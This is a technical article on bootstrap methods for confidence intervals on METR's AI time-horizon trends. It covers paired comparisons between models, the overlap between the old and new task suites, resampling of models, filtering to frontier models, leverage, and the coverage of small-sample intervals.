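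METR's written descriptions don't make clear whether its trend interval uses the same draw for all AI models or a separate draw for each. In its March 2026 note, METR says that it runs the bootstrap for confidence intervals "independently for each LLM", but the note is about the horizons of single AI models, for which the choice makes no difference, and it doesn't describe the trend interval. Kwa and colleagues list the three stages of drawing for the trend without saying which method they use.

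METR's analysis code is public. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post about how a task's length relates to an AI model's chance of success, quotes a command from it that reads all the runs from one file and takes one bootstrap file for the whole headline fit. Joint resampling would naturally produce a single file, but an analyst could also fill one with separate draws for each AI model. The two can be distinguished by whether the code draws task families once per resample or inside a loop over AI models.

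Joint resampling is the more likely reading for two reasons, though neither proves it. Kwa and colleagues say that the errors are highly correlated and draw a conclusion about the slope from that correlation, which would be odd if their own bootstrap removed it. Separate draws would also be unlikely to produce ±19% unless the earliest horizons were uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

### Overlapping intervals

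The same correlation affects comparisons between two AI models. In the earlier eight-task example, an AI model passed five tasks, failed C, E and H, and had an interval of 25% to 87.5%. Suppose a newer AI model passes the same five tasks and also C and E. Its interval is 62.5% to 100%, so the two intervals overlap from 62.5% to 87.5%.

The newer AI model passes every task that the older one passes, so it can't score lower on any set of tasks drawn from these eight. In joint resamples, where both models are scored on the same drawn tasks, they tie in the 10% of resamples that include neither C nor E, and the newer one is ahead in the other 90%. If tasks were drawn separately for each model, the newer one would fall behind in about 6% of resamples, purely because it got a harder set.

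The remedy is a paired bootstrap, which puts the interval on the difference:

1. Draw families, and tasks within them, once for both AI models.
2. Draw runs for each AI model within each drawn task.
3. Fit both curves and record the ratio of the two horizons.
4. Repeat, and take the percentile interval of the ratios.

An analyst who has already run a joint bootstrap can compare two AI models without new draws. The table of horizons has one row per resample and one column per AI model, so dividing one column by another gives the ratio of the two horizons in each resample. If the interval for that ratio excludes 1, the data support a real difference in horizon on this kind of task. Publishing only the interval for each AI model discards the information needed for this comparison.

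METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 show how much can depend on it. On the current suite the horizons are 60 minutes (32 to 106) and 121 minutes (74 to 201), so the intervals overlap between 74 and 106 minutes. Treating both intervals as symmetric on a log scale, the ratio between the horizons comes out as follows:

| Correlation between the two errors | 95% interval on the ratio |
|---|---|
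| 0 | 0.9 to 4.4 |
| 0.38 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

Any correlation above about 0.2 between errors in horizons is enough to put o3 ahead. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 for individual tasks, which suggests that the difference is real despite the overlap, although this isn't exactly the same correlation.

Small differences between models are hard to detect even with pairing. If two horizons are each uncertain by a factor of two, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when the errors are independent, 2 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1.7 when the correlation is 0.7. Kwa thinks the error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those on single horizons, which would require a correlation above 0.5. He sees little point in caring whether a new AI model is just below the previous best or 10% or 20% above it.

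### Comparing METR's old and new suites

The same problem arises when comparing estimates from two task suites that share most of their tasks. With METR's larger suite of January 2026, the estimated post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). The old interval is the wrong one for judging that change because it assumes an entirely new set of tasks. If the 155 shared tasks are unusually easy or hard, they distort both estimates in much the same way, and that error mostly cancels in the difference.

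The slope rose from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year, a gap of 0.58. If the two suites had no tasks in common, the published intervals would imply a margin of about ±0.79 on the gap, so chance could explain it. For a simple average, the actual overlap would reduce that margin to about ±0.37. The overlap is smaller among long tasks, because METR increased the number of eight-hour tasks from 14 to 31. Even if only those tasks mattered, and the new suite kept all 14 old ones, the margin would be about ±0.49. This calculation is rough because a slope is not a simple average, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

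The changes in individual horizons follow a pattern:

| AI model | Released | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
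| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

The average change is close to zero, so the suites hardly differ in overall difficulty. But the estimates for the two oldest AI models fell, while those for the five newer ones rose. A straight line through the seven changes rises by about 0.55 doublings a year, which is nearly the whole gap between the two slopes. In the terms used above, the new suite changed *g* but had almost no effect on *s*.

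METR's announcement gives no interval for the difference itself, but a paired bootstrap could supply one. It would draw families and tasks from the 243 tasks that appear in either suite, rebuild both suites from each draw, fit both trendlines and record the difference between their slopes. A shared task would then enter both suites or neither. The two lines should also use the same AI models, which METR's don't. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models on the new suite, and the number at the frontier fell from 17 to 11. Some of the difference between the slopes may come from this change in models.

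For the full series since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both suites. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old horizons, so both trendlines are fitted to the same early points. The two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell the most, are close to the average release date of the long series, where an error has almost no effect on the slope. In the series since 2023, they are the earliest models, so an error in their horizons has the largest effect on the slope.

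## Can AI models be treated as a random sample?

Every resample behind METR's intervals for the doubling time contains the same AI models with the same release dates. The intervals therefore don't describe how the trendline might have differed if developers had released other models. An analyst can resample the models too, but whether that makes sense depends on what the trendline is supposed to describe.

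### Census or sample

The objection to resampling AI models is that they don't come from a wider population. There are few frontier releases, and METR's list includes most of them. For a sample of *n* units from a finite population of *N*, sampling theory multiplies the variance by 1 − *n*/*N*. If METR had tested 12 of 15 frontier releases, picked at random, its interval for sampling error would be 45% as wide as the usual formula gives. If it had tested all 15, the width would be zero. On this view, the 207-day doubling time describes past releases, and only errors in measuring the horizons can make it wrong.

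The argument for resampling AI models is that people usually use the trend as a claim about the process that turns research, money and computing power into longer horizons, rather than as a record of the past. That process could have produced somewhat different releases if, for example, one training run had failed or another had gone unusually well. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* describes the general idea of a superpopulation, in which the analyst treats a finite population as a sample from an infinite one. Kwa and colleagues extend their line into the future, which only makes sense if the line describes a process. A forecast therefore needs to include the uncertainty from AI models, which a description of the past can leave out.

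METR's list of AI models is incomplete. In May 2026, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent AI models without a published horizon. It prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, and it sometimes tests an AI model out of curiosity. When it enlarged its suite, it also left out some AI models that were no longer available and some that had been far from the frontier. Because these gaps aren't random, the finite population correction wouldn't apply.

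### Three ways to redraw AI models

METR's January table lists horizons on both suites for seven AI models, which make a convenient example. A least-squares line through their current horizons rises by 2.65 doublings a year, a doubling time of 138 days. METR's estimate, from 11 AI models, is 131 days. Each model's residual is the vertical distance from the line to its point.

| AI model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Line's value (minutes) | Residual (doublings) |
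|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 75 | −0.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 97 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 117 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 172 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 297 | +0.1 |

The pairs bootstrap draws whole points:

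1. Draw seven AI models with replacement, keeping each one's release date and horizon together.
2. Fit the line to the drawn points and record the slope.
3. Repeat, and take the percentile interval of the slopes.

Resampling AI models together with their dates and horizons assumes that the models are independent draws from one population. The scatter around the line may be larger in some years than in others, but *The pigeonhole bootstrap* notes that this method gives reliable results for a regression even when the errors have unequal variance. However, the dates change from one resample to the next. Nearly one resample in ten contains neither version of GPT-4, and the slope in those resamples depends on nine months of releases.

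The residual bootstrap keeps the dates fixed:

1. Fit the line to the real data and record the seven residuals.
2. For each release date, draw one of the seven residuals with replacement and add it to the line's value there.
3. Refit the line, record the slope, and repeat.

One resample might pair GPT-5's date with the residual from the November version of GPT-4, which would give GPT-5 a horizon of 90 minutes. This scheme assumes the true trend is straight, the deviations from it are independent, and any of them could equally well have occurred at any date.

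The wild bootstrap also keeps the dates fixed, but it leaves each residual with its own AI model and flips the residual's sign with probability one half. In each resample, GPT-5's horizon is therefore either 214 or 138 minutes. Like the residual bootstrap, it requires a straight trend and independent deviations, but it allows the size of the deviations to vary with date.

For a straight line, the variance of the slope under the last two schemes has an exact formula. Let *x_i* be an AI model's release date minus the average date, and *e_i* its residual:

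$$\text{residual: }\ \frac{\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}\qquad\qquad \text{wild: }\ \frac{\sum_i x_i^2e_i^2}{\big(\sum_i x_i^2\big)^2}$$

On the seven AI models, the residual bootstrap gives a 95% uncertainty of about ±15% of the slope, and the wild bootstrap about ±20%. The difference comes from the two versions of GPT-4, which have the largest residuals and are furthest from the average date. The residual bootstrap often moves these large residuals to the middle of the series, where they barely affect the slope, while the wild bootstrap keeps them at the early end. With many AI models, the pairs bootstrap approaches the wild one. The residual bootstrap assumes equal scatter at all dates, which is doubtful because early horizons depend on different tasks from recent ones. The wild bootstrap is therefore the safer of the two schemes with fixed dates.

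### Why releases are not independent

All three schemes treat each release as a separate piece of evidence, but developers often release improved versions of an AI model they already have. Kwa and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 18 minutes in its June 2024 version and 29 minutes in its October version. That is 0.67 doublings in four months, close to the 0.60 predicted by a 207-day doubling time, so the second version is almost exactly as far from the trendline as the first. By contrast, the two versions of GPT-4 have nearly equal horizons on the current suite, so the later one falls well below the line. In both cases the second horizon depends on the first, so counting them as two independent draws overstates the evidence.

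Techniques also spread between developers. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may be partly due to reinforcement learning on outcomes, a training method that rewards an AI model for completing a task, and note that this could have been a one-time boost. If several developers adopt such a method within a year, all their releases rise relative to the old trend for the same reason, so those data points are not independent.

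Developers also choose when to release. A developer may hold an AI model back until it beats a rival's, or release it early because a rival has released first. Such timing links one developer's release date to the horizon of another's model. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out within days of each other in August 2025, as did GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, though neither pair necessarily reflects a race.

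A constant delay between training and release would shift the whole line sideways without changing its slope, but a changing delay would alter the slope. If the delay shrank from a year to six months over a six-year series, the training dates would span six and a half years, and the slope measured against them would be about 8% lower. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated training dates and list this among the checks that left their results largely unchanged. For two early points, they tested later substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent to the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were no longer available, and plotted them at the original release dates.

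### Drawing blocks or developers

If neighbouring releases are correlated, an analyst can resample them in blocks. For example, the analyst can put the AI models in date order, divide them into groups of three, and use a wild bootstrap that flips the signs of all the residuals in a group together, which preserves the correlation within each group.

Correlation within groups reduces the effective sample size. By the formula for repeated runs, AI models in groups of *m* with correlation ρ have an effective sample size of roughly their total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With a correlation of one half, twelve AI models in groups of three provide about as much information as six independent ones, and the interval should be about 40% wider than if all twelve were independent. But the block bootstrap has to estimate that width from only four groups, which is very little data.

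Drawing whole developers is worse. Kwa and colleagues report success rates for 15 AI models, 11 from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. If an analyst draws two developers with replacement, half of the resamples contain both and reproduce the original data. A quarter contain only OpenAI's models, and a quarter contain only Anthropic's, which were all released in 2024 or 2025. The bootstrap distribution therefore has only three possible slopes. Drawing developers also would not account for techniques that spread from one to the other.

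With so few units, assuming a range of correlations and widening the interval accordingly is more informative. This replaces an estimate with an assumption, but readers can at least see the assumption.

### When only record-setters enter the fit

A frontier trendline usually leaves out AI models that were behind the best when they came out. Under the strictest version of this rule, an AI model enters the fit only if its horizon is longer than that of every earlier model. The points are then running maxima, and the ordinary bootstrap works badly for maxima. Bickel and Freedman showed this in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (1981) for the largest of *n* draws from a uniform distribution. The largest value in a resample can't exceed the largest value in the data, and equals it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is 65% for *n* = 12. New samples from the same distribution would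 have a different maximum almost every time. More data doesn't fix this, because the probability levels off at 63%.

The ten AI models from 2025 in METR's January table show how the filter interacts with resampling. These are horizons on the old suite:

| AI model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Sets a record | Sets a record if o3 and GPT-5 are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 | yes | yes |
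| o3 | April | 94 | yes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 75 | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 114 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | yes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 | no | yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | yes | yes |

If o3 had never existed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would both have beaten every earlier AI model in May. An analyst who filters first and then draws from the seven record-setters leaves both Claude models out of every draw, even the draws that don't include o3. The right order is to draw from all the measured AI models, sort the draw by date, drop every model that doesn't beat the earlier ones in the draw, and then fit the line.

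Redrawing tasks also changes which model holds the record. Grok 4's horizon is only 16% longer than o3's. If their errors are correlated at between 0.38 and 0.7, Grok 4's horizon is shorter than o3's in about a third of task resamples. The analyst should therefore reapply the filter for record-holding models whenever the horizons change, even if the analysis never redraws the models themselves.

Reapplying the frontier filter to each resample doesn't fix the bootstrap's problem with maxima. A resample leaves out about a third of the AI models and adds no new ones, so its frontier is never higher than the frontier in the original sample and is sometimes lower. If the frontier drops by a similar amount at every date, the slope of the fitted line changes less than its height. Fitting a line to all the measured AI models is more reliable, though that line describes typical releases as well as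 the best ones.

METR's rule for selecting frontier models doesn't strictly require each one to set a new record. Kwa and colleagues include Claude 3 Opus in their main result with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, although the November version of GPT-4 had already reached 8.6 minutes. Including near misses makes the data less like running maxima, but an analyst needs an exact rule to repeat the selection in code. Their three-stage bootstrap doesn't reselect the frontier models.

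METR also counts 11 of the 14 AI models in the current suite as state of the art, which leaves only three that could replace a missing record-setter. There are so few partly because METR saw little reason to retest models far from the frontier. Skipping those models is sensible for estimating the trendline, but it removes the data needed to check how much the line depends on the selection.

### Redrawing tasks and AI models together

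An interval for the process behind the trend requires resampling both AI models and tasks. If an unlucky choice of tasks shifts every horizon equally, or by an amount that grows steadily with release date, the error changes the fitted line but not the residuals, so resampling models doesn't capture it. Resampling tasks alone doesn't measure how far real releases scatter around the underlying trend.

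Tasks are not nested within AI models, because every AI model attempts the same ones. The results form a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each task, which statisticians call a crossed design. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet:

1. Draw AI models with replacement.
2. Draw task families with replacement, and tasks within them, once for all the AI models.
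3. Keep the runs of each drawn AI model at each drawn task.
4. Refit the curves, reapply the frontier filter and refit the line.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) shows how often each response is counted, using an example in which people respond to words. If a resample includes one person twice and one word three times, each response by that person to that word appears six times. About 40% of the person–word pairs appear at least once in a resample.

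For time horizons, an analyst can add uncertainty from AI models without any new logistic fits. The analyst takes the table of horizons from a joint task bootstrap, draws AI models with replacement within each resample, and fits the trendline to their horizons.

No version of this is exact. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no resampling scheme gives the correct variance for crossed data, even for the plain average of a complete table. Drawing rows and columns independently comes close and errs on the wide side. For a table of *R* AI models and *C* tasks, the true variance of the average is

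$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

where σ²_A is the variance between AI models, σ²_B the variance between tasks, and σ²_E the variance of whatever is peculiar to one AI model on one task. With 12 AI models and 80 independent tasks, the pigeonhole bootstrap multiplies the three terms by 0.92, 0.99 and 2.8 on average. Only the last is badly wrong, and dividing by *RC* usually makes it small.

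*The pigeonhole bootstrap* shows that the method stays mildly conservative in large tables with many gaps and unequal variances. It also considers correcting the variance estimate by subtracting twice the variance from a naive bootstrap of single cells. The corrected estimate can be negative, and the paper suggests that accepting a slightly wide histogram may be preferable.

The theory for averages extends to the slope of a trendline. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid for a broad class of estimators that includes least squares. The proof is asymptotic, meaning that it applies as the numbers of rows and columns both become large, so it does not guarantee validity for a dozen AI models. The theory also requires exchangeable rows, meaning that shuffling the AI models' labels would not change the probabilities. Successive versions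 of one AI model break that condition, just as they do in the simpler schemes.

### How METR separates the sources

Kwa and colleagues did redraw AI models, but in a sensitivity analysis rather than for their headline interval. One figure shows how far different sources of noise move the date at which their trend would reach a time horizon of one month. Each row comes from 10,000 random perturbations of the data:

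| Row of the figure | What varies |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | Which attempts each AI model made |
| AI models | Which AI models enter the trend |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of settings for the curve fits |
| Human baseline noise | Each task's length, multiplied by a random factor |

The shaded region around METR's main trendline comes from tasks and runs together. The figure combines all five sources of uncertainty into an overall estimate for the past trend, and does the same for the trend since 2024. The overall estimate therefore includes uncertainty from the AI models, but the ±19% on the doubling time does not, and neither do METR's intervals from January 2026. It is unclear from METR's description whether the overall estimate resamples tasks and AI models together or combines the separate results in some other way.

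According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks and runs contribute most of the uncertainty. Their published figures make this plausible. They report that the line explains at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (an *R*² of 0.96). For *n* independent points, the ordinary regression formula gives the standard error of the slope, as a fraction of the slope, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2\,(n-2)}}$$

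For 12 AI models and an *R*² of 0.96, the slope's relative standard error is 6.5%, which gives a 95% uncertainty of about ±13%. Combining this with METR's ±19% would give ±23% if the two sources of error were independent. Some of that increase is double counting, because the residuals already include the part of the measurement error that differs between AI models.

Dependence between releases, by contrast, increases the uncertainty. If 12 AI models provide only as much information about the slope as six independent ones, the ±13% becomes ±18% and the combined figure becomes ±26%. The AI models then contribute almost as much uncertainty as the tasks and runs.

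## What goes wrong when only a handful of AI models feed the fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate trendline to AI models from 2024 and 2025, but they have little confidence in it because only seven frontier models came out in that time. Seven points are few for any method, and some versions of the bootstrap do worse with so few than the textbook regression formula does. Hesterberg notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and thinks they should do the opposite.

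METR's published intervals avoid most of these problems because they keep the AI models fixed. The problems start when an analyst also resamples the AI models, or their deviations from the line. The example here is again the seven AI models from the previous section, which run from the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Their line has a slope of 2.65 doublings a year, a doubling time of 138 days.

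### Resamples that lose one end of the series

When a fit uses seven AI models, the pairs bootstrap draws seven times from them with replacement. Each draw misses a given AI model with probability 6/7, so a whole resample misses it with probability (6/7)⁷, or 34%. On average, a resample contains 4.6 different AI models.

| Different AI models in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6% |
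| 6 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 42.8% |
| 4 | 35.7% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 1 | about 1 in 118,000 |

A resample that contains one AI model seven times has no slope, because the least-squares formula divides zero by zero. With two different AI models, the line passes exactly through both, and the slope can be almost anything. The two versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, give a doubling time of 16 years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, released seven weeks apart, give 50 days. o3 and Claude Opus 4 give a declining trend, because Claude Opus 4 came out later and has the shorter horizon. Resamples with only one or two different AI models are too rare to determine a 95% interval on their own, but 8% of resamples contain three or fewer, which is more than the 5% that the interval excludes.

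The slope also depends heavily on which versions of GPT-4 are in the draw, since they are the only AI models from before 2025. The last column shows the doubling time when every other AI model appears once:

| Versions of GPT-4 in the resample | Share of resamples | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.5% | 138 |
| Only the first | 24.5% | 153 |
| Only the November version | 24.5% | 113 |
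| Neither | 9.5% | 118 |

With only a handful of AI models, a histogram of the resampled slopes is lumpy, and drawing more resamples doesn't smooth it because there are few distinct ones to draw. Seven AI models have only 1,716 possible resamples, ignoring order, so a computer could go through all of them. Twelve AI models have about 1.35 million.

Hesterberg warns of the same problem in regressions where one category is rare. If a resample includes only one or two observations from that category, the software still returns an estimate, without warning that it is close to meaningless.

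### Why redrawn residuals make the interval too narrow

The residual bootstrap keeps every release date, so every resample covers the full date range. Its intervals are still too narrow, for two other reasons.

Least squares puts the line as close to the points as it can, so the points are usually closer to the fitted line than to the true one. The extreme case is a fit to two AI models, where both residuals are zero and the bootstrap would report an interval of zero width. In general, if the deviations from the true line have variance σ², the residuals satisfy

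$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e_i^2\Big]=(n-2)\,\sigma^2$$

where the 2 stands for the two numbers that the fit chose, the intercept and the slope. The bootstrap draws from *n* residuals whose variance is their sum of squares divided by *n*, so on average it uses a variance of σ²(*n* − 2)/*n*. The resulting interval is too narrow by a factor of about √((*n* − 2)/*n*), or 0.85 for seven AI models. Hesterberg gives the same factor for regressions in general, with the number of fitted coefficients in place of the 2.

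The other reason is that seven residuals give only a rough estimate of the noise level. A percentile interval ignores this uncertainty and extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, the cutoff for a normal distribution. Student's *t* distribution accounts for it, and its cutoff with seven points and two fitted numbers is 2.57. Using the normal cutoff instead narrows the interval by a further factor of 0.76.

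| AI models in the fit | Factor from small residuals | Factor from the normal cutoff | Width relative to the correct interval | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 48% | 77% |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 64% | 84% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 89% | 92% |

These figures assume that the trend is linear, that deviations from it are independent and normally distributed with the same variance at all dates, and that the bootstrap distribution of the slope is roughly normal. If releases are correlated, coverage is even lower.

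In the example, the residual bootstrap gave ±15%, or 120 to 163 days. Correcting for both factors gives ±24%, or 111 to 181 days.

A large total sample doesn't always protect against this narrowness. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare fraud that sampled two people from each of many groups. Resampling within the groups made the standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2), because the bias depends on the size of each group, not the size of the whole survey. METR's long series has a similar weakness. Its original suite has about 60 task families, but the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend almost entirely on five of them. About 0.5% of resamples contain none of the five, so they include hardly any tasks that those two AI models can pass.

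### Leverage and leave-one-out refits

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the AI models' log₂ horizons. If *x_i* is an AI model's release date minus the average date, doubling its horizon changes the slope by *x_i*/Σ*x*². An AI model released on the average date has no effect on the slope, and those released furthest from it have the most.

Statisticians measure this with leverage:

$$\ell_i=\frac1n+\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

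If an AI model's horizon rises by one doubling, the fitted line at its release date rises by ℓ doublings, where ℓ is the model's leverage. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the average for seven AI models is 0.29. The first GPT-4 has a leverage of 0.64. Because it so strongly influences the fitted line, its residual of 0.74 doublings understates how unusual it is. A line fitted to the other six AI models would predict a horizon of 51 seconds for it, about a quarter of the measured 3.5 minutes.

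Leave-one-out refitting removes each AI model in turn and fits the line to the rest. For a straight line there is a shortcut:

$$\hat b_{(i)}=\hat b-\frac{x_i\,e_i}{(1-\ell_i)\sum_j x_j^2}$$

Applied to the horizons in METR's January table, it gives:

| AI model left out | Leverage | Slope (doublings per year) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.65 | 138 |
| GPT-4, first version | 0.64 | 3.23 | 113 |
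| GPT-4, November version | 0.33 | 2.39 | 153 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 2.66 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.18 | 2.67 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 2.60 | 141 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 2.62 | 139 |

Leaving out any one of the five AI models from 2025 changes the doubling time by less than 2%. Leaving out either version of GPT-4 changes it by more than 10%, with one omission raising it and the other lowering it. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost as much leverage as the November version of GPT-4 but hardly affects the slope, because it is close to the line fitted to the other models.

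A trendline fitted to seven models isn't always this fragile. METR's older suite provides horizons for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out between March 2024 and April 2025 without a long gap. The line fitted to all seven has a doubling time of 111 days, and leaving out any one model gives between 106 and 115 days. But leaving out one model at a time can't reveal errors that grow steadily with release date, because those errors tilt all the refitted lines together.

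Kwa and colleagues ran into the leverage problem in their exploratory work. On tasks of a minute or longer, AI models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of about six months, but only two of them, both versions of GPT-4, were from 2023. Using only the 2024 releases gave about three months. They concluded that extrapolating from so little data wouldn't be robust, and wrote the 66 short questions so they could add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

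If the noise in each horizon is the same, extending the series from seven AI models spread evenly over two years to twelve spread evenly over six reduces the uncertainty in the slope by a factor of 3.7. But the added points then have most of the leverage. Based on public release dates, GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about two thirds of Σ*x*² in the twelve-model series.

Adding an AI model can change the results as much as removing one, especially when the analysis estimates difficulty and ability together. In February 2026, an analyst tried to predict METR's horizons for two new AI models from their scores on other benchmarks. The method rated ten benchmarks for difficulty and the AI models for ability, then fitted METR's horizons to the ability ratings of eight AI models. The first fit put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Soon afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many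 benchmark scores, and adding them changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks. The refit put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and predicted a horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR had published no new horizons between the two fits. Its own horizons can't shift this way because each is fitted separately.

### Why pairs resampling can err in either direction

Leverage makes the pairs bootstrap too narrow in some series, while missing dates make it too wide in others.

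In large samples, the pairs bootstrap gives about the same variance as the wild bootstrap, whose formula uses each AI model's squared residual. The expected square of a residual is σ²(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the AI model's leverage, so the formula underestimates the noise most at the release dates that most affect the slope. With the seven release dates in the example and equal noise at each, the formula's standard error would be about 26% too small on average, compared with 15% for the residual bootstrap.

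In small samples, missing dates counteract this. A resample without the earliest AI models covers a shorter span, so its slope varies more. In the example, the differences between the four GPT-4 groups alone give the slope a standard deviation of about 12%, compared with 10% from the wild formula, and differences within the groups add to the 12%.

The width of the interval depends on both the AI models' release dates and chance. If the earliest model happens to lie on the line through the others, leaving it out barely changes the fit, and the interval is narrow. If that model's time horizon were four times as long, the interval would be wide, although the true noise might be the same in both cases.

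### How often the intervals miss in simulations

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the analyst knows the true slope. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) tested inference methods on simulated datasets of 5 to 30 groups, with 30 observations per group. The explanatory variable and the error each had one part shared by the whole group and one part specific to the observation. They generated 1,000 datasets for each number of groups, used 399 resamples per dataset, and counted how often each method rejected the true slope at the 5% level, which is also how often a matching 95% interval would miss it.

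Several of their methods are studentised, meaning that they divide each resampled slope's distance from the original estimate by that slope's standard error, rather than using the slope itself. They also tested the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew.

| Method | Missed with 5 groups | With 10 groups | With 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, ignoring groups | 42.6% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
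| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Leave-one-out standard error | 8.8% | 8.4% | 5.7% |
| Pairs bootstrap, standard error only | 15.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| BCa bootstrap, pairs | 16.1% | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Studentised pairs bootstrap | 8.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| Studentised residual bootstrap | 3.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Studentised wild bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

With ten groups, increasing the group size from two observations to 100 barely changed the results, except that the ordinary formula did worse. Adding near-identical versions of the same AI model to a trendline fit therefore does little to improve coverage.

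In the variant most like a trendline, the explanatory variable was constant within each group, much as AI models released together share a date. With ten groups, intervals missed the true value 18.3% of the time using the clustered standard error, 10% using BCa, 6.3% using the pairs bootstrap standard error and 4.5% using the studentised wild bootstrap.

Cameron and colleagues also used 21 years of real wage data from US states and assigned an invented policy with no effect to half of them. With six states, the pairs bootstrap standard error led to a false rejection only 0.1% of the time, so its intervals were far too wide. The same method had missed 15.2% of the time with five simulated groups. Cameron and colleagues suspect that many resamples contained only one state with the policy or only one without it, so the fit matched that state perfectly. GPT-4's two versions are in a similar position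 in the seven-model series. The studentised wild bootstrap falsely rejected 6.7% of the time with six states, though it too can fail badly if only one or two groups have the policy.

Hesterberg studied averages instead of slopes. For a normal population, small residual spread and the normal cutoff together make an interval miss 7.7% of the time on each side with five observations and 4.8% with ten, when the target is 2.5%. In simulations with 10,000 samples for most sample sizes and 10,000 resamples of each sample, the percentile interval did poorly in small samples, while the ordinary *t* interval and the studentised bootstrap did very well even in the smallest.

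No method did well in small samples from a strongly skewed population. For an exponential distribution, the studentised bootstrap needed about 100 observations to bring its error rate on each side within 10% of the target, while the percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the *t* interval about 5,000. With only seven AI models, it is hard to tell whether their deviations from a trendline are skewed.

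### Which corrections work below ten AI models

Applied to the same seven AI models, the available corrections give very different intervals:

| Method | 95% uncertainty in the slope | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bootstrap, uncorrected | ±15% | 120 to 163 |
| Residual bootstrap, residuals multiplied by √(*n*/(*n* − 2)) | ±18% | 117 to 169 |
| Regression formula with the *t* cutoff | ±24% | 111 to 181 |
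| Wild bootstrap, uncorrected | ±20% | 115 to 173 |
| Wild bootstrap, residuals divided by √(1 − ℓ) | ±31% | 106 to 199 |
| Leave-one-out standard error with the *t* cutoff | ±57% | 88 to 319 |

Rescaling corrects only for residuals being too small, so the residual bootstrap also needs the *t* cutoff. With both corrections, it gives the same ±24% as the regression formula, which needs no resampling. The formula is the natural default if the scatter is similar at all dates.

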